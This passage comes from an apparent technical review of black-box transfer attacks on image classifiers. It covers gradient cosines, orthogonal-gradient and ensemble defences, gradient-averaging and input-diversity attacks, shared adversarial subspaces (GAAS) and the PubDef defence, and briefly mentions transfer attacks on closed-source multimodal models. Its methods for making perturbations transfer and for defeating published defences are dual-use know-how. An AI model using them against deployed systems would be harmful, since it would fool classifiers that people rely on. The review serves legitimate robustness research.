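The median transfer success was about 92% for the parallel pairs and about 17% for the perpendicular pairs, counting only transfers that would also escape a detector that flags disagreement between the two networks. The difference is far too large to be chance variation among sixteen pairs. Because the two groups had the same architecture and task, this is much stronger evidence than the correlations that gradient angle has a causal role in transfer.

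The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the l∞ budget was 1.0, more than three times the 0.3 used elsewhere in the paper. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, this budget allows any change to the image, and the first-order formula offers little guarantee for perturbations that large. Second, the training may have changed more than the angle. Adam and colleagues found that LeNets with longer gradients were easier to fool, and they warn that gradient length can confound comparisons of robustness.

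The same paper reports correlations of 0.99 or higher between cosine and transfer, but these are weaker evidence than they look. They come from a single LeNet with variational autoencoders (networks trained to compress and reconstruct their input) switched on or off at three points. The researchers attacked the version with all three switched on and tried the perturbations on the other versions. Three of the other versions also had an autoencoder at the input, and their cosines with the attacked version were between 0.65 and 0.77. The remaining three had cosines between 0.19 and 0.25. Under the strongest attack, transfer was at least 77% in the first group and at most 0.3% in the second. Two tight clusters this far apart produce a correlation close to 1 regardless of how cosine and transfer are related within each cluster.

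Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, turned the idea into a defence for larger networks. They first train an ordinary reference model and freeze it, then train a second model on the usual loss plus λ times the cosine between the two models' gradients, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The last column is the reported gain in robustness over an ordinary retrained network, against a momentum attack that can change each pixel by up to 5% of its range.

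| Architecture | Cosine, two ordinary models | Cosine, orthogonal model and reference | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, orthogonal | Gain in robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.383 | 0.007 | 90.5% | 86.2% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.134 | 0.002 | 91.4% | 88.0% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.151 | 0.003 | 92.5% | 87.0% | 17.4% |

The penalty removed almost all of the alignment in every case, but the gains varied widely. Jalwana and colleagues suggest that the skip connections in ResNets, which carry signals past some of the layers, help perturbations transfer. Another possible reason is that ordinary ResNets were already less aligned, so the penalty had less to remove.

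For VGG-11, the gain was smallest against the one-step sign attack (36.7%) and largest against projected gradient descent, an iterative attack (67.8%). The first-order formula describes a single small step, so one would expect the opposite. Part of the explanation may be that two gradients can be perpendicular and still agree in sign on the inputs that matter most to the target.

The ImageNet experiments used VGG-16. Gradients of ordinary versions had a cosine of 0.52 with one another, largely because each version was a copy of the same pretrained network with its last layers retrained. With λ at 100, the cosine fell to 0.002, accuracy fell from 58% to 53%, and training time rose from about three hours to 70 hours. Perturbations from ResNet-34, DenseNet-161 and SqueezeNet also fooled the orthogonal VGG-16 less often than an ordinary one, though none of these networks was the reference model.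 Either the reference shares part of its gradient with those networks, or the penalty makes the model more robust in some other way.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) had earlier applied a similar idea to ensembles, groups of models that decide together, by adding a training penalty called the gradient alignment loss. According to Jalwana and colleagues, this method pushes the members' gradients toward linear dependence and requires changes to all the non-linear units in the networks. Dependence could help because, for example, three gradients of equal length can point 120 degrees apart in a plane and add up to zero, so that any small step that raises one model's loss must lower another's. If the three gradients are perpendicular instead, a small step along their sum raises all three losses.

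### Attacking both models at once

Perpendicular gradients protect each of two models against perturbations computed only on the other. Adam and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an attacker who can use both gradients can do better. If the two gradients have equal length and cosine c, a step along their sum makes the same angle with each, so each model's loss rises by √((1 + c)/2) times the white-box increase.

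| Cosine between the gradients | Fraction of the white-box rise, in each model | Budget needed to match a white-box attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.4 times |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| −0.98 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| −1 | 0 | no small step works |

The 2019 paper calculates that if two models' gradients are perpendicular, an attacker must double the perturbation to fool both. It averages the two gradients, which halves the effect on each model, but the averaged step is also shorter than the original. Measured by l2 length, the perturbation needs to be only 41% larger. Either increase gives little protection, since the original perturbation was already too small to notice.

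For this reason Adam and colleagues recommend gradients that point in opposite directions. They prove that, to first order, no mixture of two exactly opposed gradients can lower both models' confidence in the right answer. A defender could then run both models and flag any image where their confidence differs by more than a threshold. They report that minimising the cosine between the gradients during training significantly reduced transfer between pairs of models.

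Charles and colleagues proved that linear classifiers that label the same training points correctly share an adversarial direction, so their gradients cannot be exactly opposed. Models B and C in the boundary-tilting example come close, with a cosine of −0.98. They still share adversarial directions, but fooling both takes about ten times the budget needed for either alone. In nonlinear networks, the gradients also change as the input moves, which is why *TRS* regularises its ensembles for smoothness as well as for low cosine.

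An iterative attack can get round low gradient alignment, as a test in the 2018 paper by Adam and colleagues shows. Their main defence switched the autoencoders on and off at random, so that an attacker would face a changing set of models with poorly aligned gradients. Perturbations made for the undefended LeNet succeeded 14% of the time against this defence, but the success rate rose to 98.4% when the attacker recomputed them against the defended model. An iterative attack runs against the different versions in turn, so it can adjust one perturbation until it fools them all. The researchers had tried only shallow networks, and they expected that networks with 25 or more layers would have too many versions for an attacker to cover.

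Jalwana and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks have often broken published defences. Their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet used perturbations from ordinary networks, so the gains apply to an attacker who does not know about the defence. An attacker who knew the training method could train an orthogonal model and generate perturbations from it, or combine it with ordinary networks as in the table above. The attack's success would depend on how closely two separately trained orthogonal models align, which the penalty does not control.

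## ImageNet networks with nearly perpendicular gradients

Jalwana and colleagues needed a training penalty to make the gradients of two copies of VGG-16 perpendicular. ImageNet networks trained separately have almost perpendicular gradients without any penalty, and perturbations still transfer between them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, which compared pretrained VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets that differ mainly in depth (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152). They tested on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks classify correctly.

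### One-step attacks on five networks

The attack moved each image one step along the source network's gradient. The root-mean-square change was about 23.5 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, or 9% of the range. The table shows the mean gradient cosine for each pair of networks and the accuracy after the attack, where low accuracy means good transfer.

| Networks A and B | Mean cosine | B's accuracy on images altered against A | A's accuracy on images altered against B |
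|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ResNet-101 | 0.04 | 13% | 19% |
| ResNet-152, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 13% | 25% |
| ResNet-101, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 11% | 19% |
| VGG-16, ResNet-152 | 0.02 | 20% | 20% |
| VGG-16, ResNet-101 | 0.02 | 16% | 23% |
| VGG-16, ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 15% | 25% |
| VGG-16, GoogLeNet | 0.02 | 7% | 19% |
| GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 | 0.01 | 25% | 12% |
| GoogLeNet, ResNet-101 | 0.01 | 25% | 13% |
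| GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 17% | 14% |

Random noise of the same size left the five networks between 67% and 86% accurate, so the direction of the step caused most of the drop in accuracy. GoogLeNet was the most sensitive to noise, which probably explains part of its low accuracy in the table.

The cosines between the gradients are 4 to 15 times the chance level of 0.0026 for images of this size, although Liu and colleagues describe the gradients as orthogonal. The cosines are also a poor predictor of which pairs transfer well. Average accuracy after the attack was 17% for pairs with a cosine of 0.03 or 0.04, 18% for pairs at 0.02, and 18% for pairs at 0.01. Demontis and colleagues found a strong correlation between cosine and transfer across their digit classifiers, but their cosines covered a much wider range. Each accuracy is also uncertain by about 4 percentage points because it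 was measured on only 100 images.

### Decision boundaries on a plane

To study the decision boundaries directly, Liu and colleagues perturbed a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. They recorded the label each network gave at each point in that plane.

For every network, the points with the correct label formed a closed region around the original photograph, and the outlines of the five regions nearly coincided. All five regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, even though the other four networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular to VGG-16's.

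Two models can have decision boundaries close to each other even when their gradients are perpendicular, because a gradient describes the loss at a single point, while the boundary may lie many units away. Their loss surfaces can slope in different directions at the photograph even if both rise steeply at about the same distance from it.

VGG-16's region also contained a small hole, close to the photograph, where only VGG-16 gave a wrong label. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes may explain why the smallest adversarial perturbations transfer badly. Their iterative attack with smaller root-mean-square changes, of 1.2 to 1.6, fooled the source network on all 100 images, but the other networks stayed 84% to 100% accurate.

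The plots cover one photograph on one plane, so they illustrate how boundaries can line up but not how often they do. Tramèr and colleagues later studied the gaps between boundaries more systematically.

The networks' wrong labels also matched to some extent. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label for all three ResNets was "orange". In a larger test, Liu and colleagues altered the 100 images with a stronger iterative attack on VGG-16. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, although there were 999 wrong labels available. Some labels were common across all the networks, and "jigsaw puzzle" made up 7% to 15% of each network's answers. But if the networks had given that label independently, they would have matched on it in only about 2% of cases. The remaining matches must depend on the image, perhaps because some classes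 look alike.

Agreement was much weaker when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Iterative attacks on one network made that network give the chosen label every time, but other networks gave it at most 4% of the time. One-step attacks cannot produce a chosen label at all, possibly because no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane.

Attacking four networks together worked better. A fifth network, which the attacker had not used, gave the attacker's chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, though the root-mean-square change to the images was larger, at about 30. When the attacker wanted any wrong label, a change of about 17 reduced the fifth network's accuracy to at most 6%.

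The cosines help to explain the improvement. Suppose four source networks have perpendicular gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of 0.02 with the target's gradient. The sum of the four gradients is twice as long as any one of them, and its inner product with the target's gradient is four times as large, so its cosine with the target's gradient is 0.04. Attacks designed to find weaknesses that several networks share also raise the cosine somewhat. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, such an attack raised the mean cosine between the sources and the held-back networks from 0.024 to 0.032.

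### The trouble for the linear account

The linear account assumes that separately trained networks learn similar weights, but Liu and colleagues concluded that this does not hold for ImageNet models. By the first-order formula, when the cosine between two models' gradients is 0.02, a transferred step has only 2% of the effect of a white-box step of the same size, so an attacker would need a perturbation 50 times as large to match it.

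The plots also showed that moving an image against VGG-16's loss gradient led out of the correct region, and much sooner than moving in the random direction. In a linear model, moving against the gradient would make the correct answer steadily more secure. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the curvature of the loss, since the gradient changes direction as the image moves further away.

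In another example, they moved a photograph along VGG-16's gradient and recorded how ResNet-152 classified it. ResNet-152 misclassified the photograph after a short distance, then alternated between correct and incorrect classifications, with errors over four separate ranges of distance in total. With a single straight decision boundary, the classification would switch only once.

### How a cosine of 0.02 can be enough

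The loss of 98% of the effect matters less when the step is very long. On a scale from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square change of 23 out of 255 is 0.09 per number. Multiplying by the square root of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image gives the l2 length of the whole step:

0.09 × 388 ≈ 35.

A step of length 35 that has a cosine of 0.02 with the target's gradient moves the image 0.02 × 35 = 0.7 along that gradient. The rest of the movement is perpendicular to the gradient and, to first order, doesn't change the loss.

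Whether 0.7 is a long way depends on how far images usually are from such networks' decision boundaries. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), an ordinary ResNet-50 drops to 50% accuracy under l2 perturbations of at most 1 × 10⁻⁷. This figure is so small that it is probably the mean squared change per input value. If so, the l2 length is √(10⁻⁷ × 150,528) ≈ 0.12, and 0.7 is about six times as long.

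The results of the same calculation, with cosines of 0.02 for the attacks and 0.0026 for noise, can be compared with the accuracies Liu and colleagues measured.

| Change to the image | l2 length | Movement along the target's gradient | Accuracy of the target networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle iterative attack | 1.8 to 2.4 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 84% to 100% |
| One-step attack | 36 | 0.7 | 7% to 25% |
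| Random noise | 36 | about 0.09, in either direction | 67% to 86% |

Only the one-step attack moves the image more than 0.12 along the target's gradient, and only that attack transfers well. This explains why changes must be far larger to transfer on ImageNet than to fool the source. It also supports the part of the linear account that says tiny effects on many inputs add up to an error.

The match is rough. The 0.12 is the length of the best perturbation for each image, and the boundary may lie further away along the gradient. The gentle attack needed a length of 1.8 to 2.4, more than 0.7, to fool its source on every image, although it did not search for the shortest change. Most importantly, the calculation uses the target's gradient at the original photograph, but in the plots the loss curves a good deal over a distance of 35.

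### Averaging out gradient noise

The cosine could also be small because each gradient contains a lot of noise specific to its network. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) propose this hypothesis in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that accurate networks have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, but that small local ripples make the gradient at any single point unreliable. Their remedy is to average the source network's gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

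A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose each network's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a part that all networks share and a private part that is perpendicular to everything else. If the cosine between two networks is 0.02, the shared part has a squared length of 0.02 and the private part 0.98. Averaging the source's gradient over m nearby points leaves the shared part alone. If the private parts at those points are unrelated, it also divides their squared length by m. The cosine between the averaged source gradient and the target's ordinary gradient is then

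0.02 / √(0.02 + 0.98/m).

This is 0.02 for a single point, 0.08 for 20 points and 0.12 for 100. It cannot exceed 0.14, because the target's gradient still contains its private part. Real gains should be smaller, since some differences between networks will be the same at every nearby point and averaging cannot remove them.

Wu and colleagues checked the cosine on 5,000 ImageNet images, with noise of standard deviation 15 on the 0-to-255 scale. For both pairs of networks, it rose steadily as they averaged over more points. They then ran iterative attacks that could change each pixel by at most 15, and gave every attack 100 gradient computations per image. The ordinary attack took 100 steps, while the averaging attack took five and averaged 20 gradients at each.

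| Source | Target | Target fooled, ordinary attack | Target fooled, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | 52.5% | 81.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 24.1% | 49.2% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The smaller number of steps does not explain the gains. In a separate test by Wu and colleagues, ordinary five-step attacks built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but those built on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time.

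They also use this difference between the two directions to argue against explaining transfer by similar decision boundaries, because similarity is symmetric. Averaging raised both figures, but the gap between them stayed large, so noise in the source model's gradient cannot be the only cause of the asymmetry.

Wu and colleagues also looked at the plane spanned by two parts of ResNet-34's gradient at one image, its component along the averaged gradient and the remainder. A small step along either part fooled ResNet-34. A small step along the averaged gradient also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the remainder did not change its answer. This supports the idea that the gradient has a part shared between models and a private part.

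Too little noise fails to smooth the ripples, and too much gives the gradient of a different region. The best standard deviation was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. ImageNet networks mostly tolerate random changes of this size, even though they are large compared with an adversarial perturbation. At a standard deviation of 15, the networks Liu and colleagues tested were still 88% to 94% accurate.

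On CIFAR-10, averaging barely helped when the source was LeNet, the least accurate of the three networks tested. An attack cannot find a shared direction that its source has not learned, and Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet's decision boundary differs too much from those of the better networks.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, tested much smaller noise. They shifted every pixel at random by at most one brightness level out of 255 and compared the network's new gradient with the original. The mean cosine was 0.64 for ResNet-50, 0.84 for VGG-16 and only 0.36 for Swin-B, an image transformer. For most adversarially trained networks it was at least 0.98.

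Noise on this scale is too weak to explain a cosine of 0.02 between separate networks. If ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed only in this noise, the cosine between them would be about √(0.64 × 0.84) = 0.73 under the simple model above. Most of the difference must come from coarser ripples, like those Wu and colleagues smoothed, or from lasting differences between the networks.

Other attacks average in different ways. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) presents VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using its variation around the current input. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) treat the private part of the gradient as fine-grained detail and filter it out. They report better transfer to commercial models that accept images, but their attack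 also changes the training objective, so the result doesn't show that the filter alone helps.

Input diversity, a widely used technique, randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. Jiang and Chen found that it raised the average success rate of attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 across four target networks from 44.0% to 58.6%, but lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7% when the attacks came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They argue that resizing distorts every gradient somewhat, so it helps only if there is noise to average away. One adversarially trained network contradicts this explanation. Its gradient was as noisy as an ordinary network's, yet input diversity still reduced transfer from it by 6.6 percentage points.

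### Alignment along the attack path

Liu and colleagues computed all of their reported cosines at the original images, where the gradient may be a poor guide to the later steps of an iterative attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), an ordinarily trained model's gradients at successive attack steps were moderately aligned at first and became less aligned as the attack continued.

Jiang and Chen compared gradient alignment at the original image with alignment along the whole attack path. They started with 500 ImageNet images and, for each of eight source–target pairs, kept those that both networks classified correctly. They ran a ten-step sign attack on these images with and without input diversity, and at each step computed the cosine between the signs of the source's and the target's gradients. They then checked whether the change in alignment from input diversity matched the change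 in transfer.

For all eight pairs, input diversity changed the alignment, averaged over all ten steps, in the same direction as the number of images that fooled the target. This would be unlikely by chance (1 in 256 if each pair were a coin toss), though the pairs shared images and some networks, so they are not fully independent.

The results for individual images differed sharply from the starting point. Jiang and Chen tested whether the alignment could predict which images would start or stop fooling the target when they turned on input diversity.

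| Alignment measured | Pairs with a significant link to the outcome | Median correlation, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| At the original image | 0 of 8 | 0.02 |
| Averaged along the attack path | 8 of 8 | 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between images, so path alignment is a weak predictor for any one image. The target's margin along the path, which measures how securely the target holds the correct answer, was a better predictor, with a median correlation of 0.34.

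Alignment at the original image was slightly informative. On average, input diversity raised it by 0.0053 for ordinary sources, or about 400 more matching signs out of 150,528. For adversarially trained sources it fell by 0.0004, and most of those changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Jiang and Chen do not think such a small shift can explain a drop in transfer of 10 to 16 percentage points.

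These results are correlations, and causation could run partly the other way. When an image gets close to the target's decision boundary, the target's gradient may change in a way that increases the alignment.

Higher alignment along the path doesn't always go with better transfer, either. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a paper on attacks on radar systems, found that VMI-FGSM kept a higher gradient cosine with the target than another attack, SSTA, for almost the whole second phase of the attack, but SSTA transferred better. The paper attributes this to VMI-FGSM fitting the exact digital input too closely, at points where the two models' weaknesses coincide. This comparison is less controlled than Jiang and Chen's, which changed one ingredient of a single attack, because SSTA and VMI-FGSM differ in more than their alignment.

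## Two MNIST networks that share about 25 adversarial directions

The input gradient gives an attacker the best direction for a small step, but other directions may also cause an error. Tramèr and colleagues found about 25 perpendicular adversarial directions shared by two MNIST networks, a number that later work has repeated.

### How many directions fit around a gradient

The Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace (GAAS) method looks for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each raise the source model's loss enough to change its answer. It relies on a result about a vector g in d dimensions and a number α between 0 and 1. The largest number of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that can each have a cosine of at least α with g is 1/α², rounded down, or d if that is smaller.

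To see why there cannot be more, call the vectors r₁, …, r_k and measure g along each of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these k components add up to at most ‖g‖₂². Each component is at least α‖g‖₂, so

kα²‖g‖₂² ≤ ‖g‖₂², and therefore k ≤ 1/α².

This many vectors can exist because the sum of any k perpendicular unit vectors, divided by √k, is also a unit vector, and its cosine with each of them is 1/√k. Rotating the whole set until this new vector points along g gives each of the k vectors a cosine of 1/√k with g, which is at least α because k is at most 1/α². In three dimensions with k = 3, g points along the diagonal of a cube and makes an angle of about 55 degrees with each of the three edges at its corner.

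For an attack, let g be the source's input gradient, ε the l2 budget and γ the rise in loss needed to change the label. A step of length ε along rᵢ raises the loss by about ε(g · rᵢ), which is enough if the cosine between rᵢ and g is at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖₂). The number of directions that fit is therefore

k = ⌊ε²‖g‖₂² / γ²⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The product ε‖g‖₂ is the rise in loss from a full step along the gradient. If that step raises the loss by 10 and a rise of 2 is enough to change the label, α is 0.2 and 25 directions fit, each at 78 degrees to the gradient. The number of directions grows with the square of the rise in loss, so a gradient step that raises the loss by twice the necessary amount allows 4 directions, and one that raises it by ten times that amount allows 100.

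In the 2017 text, the ratio for α appears upside down, as ε‖g‖₂/γ, next to a remark that the number of directions grows with γ and shrinks as ε grows. The lemma and its proof imply instead that a larger budget ε allows more directions and that an image that is harder to misclassify has fewer.

The attacker does not know γ in advance. Tramèr and colleagues tried several values for each image, tested the resulting perturbations on the source network and kept the value that produced the most errors.

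The count of 25 measures how far the perturbation budget exceeds the smallest gradient step that crosses the decision boundary, not how many separate weaknesses the network has. To first order, each direction works only because it has a small component along the gradient. Even in a linear classifier, where only movement along the weights changes the score, GAAS would find 25 directions if the budget were five times the distance to the boundary.

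### Counts for two pairs of networks

The main experiment used two fully connected MNIST networks, a two-layer source and a deeper target. Each perturbation could have an l2 length of up to 5, the same as the largest budget in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment. A second experiment used two convolutional networks with different architectures. The table also includes two other search methods that Tramèr and colleagues tried on the fully connected pair.

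| Networks | Search method | Transfer rate, one perturbation per image | Directions that fool the source | Of these, directions that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | GAAS | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Fully connected | Second-order approximation | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Search within one linear piece | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional | GAAS | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

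These counts are averages, and the number of directions varies widely between images. For the most vulnerable digits, GAAS found more than 200 directions that fooled the fully connected source network.

About 56% of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks and 15% between the convolutional ones, both much lower rates than for a plain gradient step. Part of the reason is that a plain gradient step raises the source network's loss by more than needed, and GAAS trades this surplus for more directions, each of which raises the loss by little more than needed. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation that only just fools its source network seldom fools another.

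The lemma gives the directions' average effect on the target. The vectors r₁ to r_k add up to √k times the unit vector along g. If the source's and target's gradients have a cosine of c, the k vectors' cosines with the target's gradient add up to c√k, so they average c/√k. With 25 directions and a c of 0.5, each direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the source's gradient and, on average, 0.1 with the target's. A full gradient step has a cosine of 0.5 with the target's gradient, so it has five times their average effect on the target.

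Tramèr and colleagues suggest that adversarial subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect, but at these sizes dimension alone would produce little overlap. Two randomly oriented 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space normally meet only at the image, and a direction in one has on average 6% of its squared length in the other. Sharing about 25 of 44 directions therefore suggests that something has aligned the two networks. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks' decision boundaries are very close together, and then measured the distance between them directly.

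### Random mixtures of the directions

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the perpendicular perturbations mark out a continuous region by drawing random perturbations of length 5 from the space they span. These random perturbations fooled the source model 99% of the time and the target model 89% of the time for the fully connected pair, and 80% and 63% of the time for the convolutional pair.

These rates are high, but how much evidence they add depends on how the directions were mixed, which the paper does not specify. If the weights could be positive or negative, half of the mixtures would point against the source's gradient, and a 99% success rate would be hard to explain for a nearly linear loss.

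The rates are easier to understand if all the weights were positive. Any mixture of the k directions with positive weights and a length of ε has a cosine of at least 1/√k with the gradient, so to first order it raises the loss enough to fool the source. The cosine is typically much higher, about 0.8 when the weights are drawn from the positive half of a normal distribution. Most samples would then be similar to the gradient step, which would explain why mixtures fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time when the separate directions transferred only 15% of the time.

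On either reading, the result is good evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets, but weaker evidence that two networks share many adversarial directions far from the gradient.

### Searches that found fewer directions

The second-order method was meant to find adversarial directions perpendicular to the gradient. It approximates the loss using its gradient and second derivatives, finds the best perturbation, and then repeats the search among perturbations perpendicular to that one. ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, so Tramèr and colleagues replaced the source network's ReLUs with the hyperbolic tangent, which is smooth. The second derivatives were still small, and the best perturbation lay almost exactly along the gradient. The best perturbation perpendicular to it did not fool the network.

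Another method uses the fact that a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Within the piece around an image, convex optimisation can find an adversarial example if there is one, then look for another perpendicular to the first, and continue until none is left. This worked on 93% of the test digits and found 47 directions for the most vulnerable one, but the average was under three. For 70% of the digits, none of the directions transferred. A perturbation that must stay inside the piece probably ends just past the source model's decision boundary, where transfer is poor.

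On the deeper network, the same search found no errors for any digit tested because the linear piece contained none. The fast gradient sign method still always succeeded, so the gradient remained a good guide to errors well beyond that piece.

GAAS does not suit the yes/no features of DREBIN, so Tramèr and colleagues used a variant of an attack that ranks features by how much changing them helps the attacker. They divided the highest-ranked features into groups of at most ten and changed one group at a time. The perturbations were perpendicular because the groups shared no features. At least one group fooled the source for 89% of the applications. On average, 42 groups fooled the source and 22 of those also fooled the target, while changing ten random features had no effect on accuracy. They did not check that every altered application still behaved as before. They did not expect a larger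 feature set to raise the count much, because they had kept the features that matter most for classification.

### What the number 25 depends on

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite a shared subspace of about 25 dimensions when they argue that a company can't test a model against every possible transferred attack. They do not give the dataset, the networks, the norm or the perturbation budget. Their conclusion may well be right, but the number does little to support it, because the convolutional networks in the 2017 paper it comes from shared only about two directions.

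The perturbation budget has the largest effect in the formula. If the loss were exactly linear, halving the budget from 5 to 2.5 would divide the number of directions by four, from 44 to about 11. The lemma applies only to l2 lengths, and Tramèr and colleagues describe an equivalent construction for other norms, such as l∞, as an open problem.

Paiton and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so GAAS clips any that fall outside this range before passing the image to the network, and clipping changes the direction of a perturbation. When they repeated the construction on 100 MNIST digits, no pair of clipped perturbations was exactly perpendicular. They conclude that the 2017 estimates describe ill-defined subspaces.

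A rough calculation shows that clipping could have a large effect. Most of an MNIST image is black, and clipping removes any change that would make a black pixel darker. If the changes to these pixels were random and normally distributed, two unrelated perturbations would have a cosine of about 0.32 over the black area after clipping, instead of about 0. They would also be shorter than the stated budget. Vectors at such angles generally still span as many dimensions as there are vectors, so clipping does not reduce the 25 directions to a handful. But the directions are more similar than orthogonal ones would be, and the lemma no longer gives their exact number.

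### One image, many images, many models

GAAS starts again from the gradient at each image, so it does not show whether the 25 directions for one image are related to the 25 for another. Universal perturbations, which are single patterns that each fool a network on many images, address that question. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described them in 2017, and Paiton and colleagues report that they share a common subspace of directions that transfer well between inputs. According to Cox and Bunzel, universal perturbations can also mislead more than one model. Reusing one pattern on many images is more convenient for an attacker than computing 25 directions for each, but that pattern does not have to point toward the nearest boundary for any particular image.

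Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, ran 11 attack algorithms on each of 24 publicly available CIFAR-10 models, which gave 264 perturbations of every test image. Twelve of the models had ordinary training, four were trained to resist l∞ perturbations, four to resist l2 perturbations, and four to resist common image corruptions.

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. For three randomly chosen images, about 15 components accounted for 90% of the variance in each of the two adversarially trained groups, and the first component alone accounted for about 20%.

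Four models and 11 algorithms give 44 perturbations, which can vary along at most 43 directions. If the perturbations were unrelated and of equal length, about 39 components would be needed to reach 90% of the variance. That is a better baseline for the 15 components than the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Fifteen is low by comparison, but part of the reduction must come from running several algorithms on the same model.

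The same problem affects the average cosines between perturbations.

| Pairs of perturbations | Mean cosine | Share of pairs from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Within the l∞-trained group | 0.23 | 23% |
| Within the l2-trained group | 0.24 | 23% |
| Between the l∞-trained and l2-trained groups | 0.17 | none |
| Within the ordinary group | 0.04 | 8% |

The third row is the clearest evidence that separate models share directions, because every pair comes from two different models and 0.17 is about nine times the typical chance cosine for CIFAR-10. The figure for ordinary models is only about twice the chance level, and pairs from the same model could account for most of it. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary models, for which the principal component analysis gives the least support for a small shared subspace.

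Sitawarin and colleagues built the *PubDef* defence by training a network on perturbations from only four public models, one from each group, all made with the same algorithm. The network was 90.3% accurate against those perturbations and 88.6% accurate against the most damaging of all 264 attacks. They suspect that transferable perturbations have a low-dimensional structure, which would explain why perturbations from four models were almost enough to defend against the rest.

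However, the examples had to cover all the groups. Leaving out the corruption-trained source reduced accuracy under the most damaging attack to 56.9%, and leaving out the l2-trained source reduced it to 60.1%. Leaving out the ordinary source reduced it only to 83.4%. Perturbations from the different groups therefore cannot all lie in one small subspace that could be found using any few models.

An iterative attack with full access to the defended network reduced its accuracy to 0%. Training had removed most of the directions it shared with public models, but the network still had adversarial directions of its own.

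Researchers have also measured dimension by how quickly an input's neighbours accumulate as the distance from it grows. In d-dimensional data, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^d. Ma and colleagues proposed using this local intrinsic dimensionality, computed from a network's internal activations, to characterise adversarial subspaces. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained detectors based on it and tested them on adversarial examples made on another network. On MNIST, the strongest transferred attacks reduced the target network's accuracy to about 5% or less, and the detectors caught only 31% to 36% of these examples, so this measure mostly fails to distinguish transferable examples.

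### Fifty close directions in a single network

Paiton and colleagues avoid the problems with GAAS by searching for the boundary directly. For each image, an optimiser finds the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. The optimiser keeps the pixels within their permitted range, so no clipping is necessary. The search reached its limit of 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 test image.

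Their results also show how much the number of adversarial directions depends on the perturbation budget. The table lists the directions in order of distance and gives, for each one, the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks when an attacker can use only that direction.

| Dataset and budget (l2) | Closest direction | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 51% | 70% | 79% | 84% |
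| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 2% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, 2 | 2% | 48% | 84% | 94% |
| MNIST, 4 | 0% | 0.2% | 15% | 33% |
| MNIST, 6 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 17% |

With a perturbation budget of 2, about half of the MNIST digits have at least three adversarial directions, and few have ten. With a budget of 4, two thirds have at least ten. On CIFAR-10, nearly every image has at least ten with a budget of only 0.25, so the decision boundary is much closer in many more directions than on MNIST.

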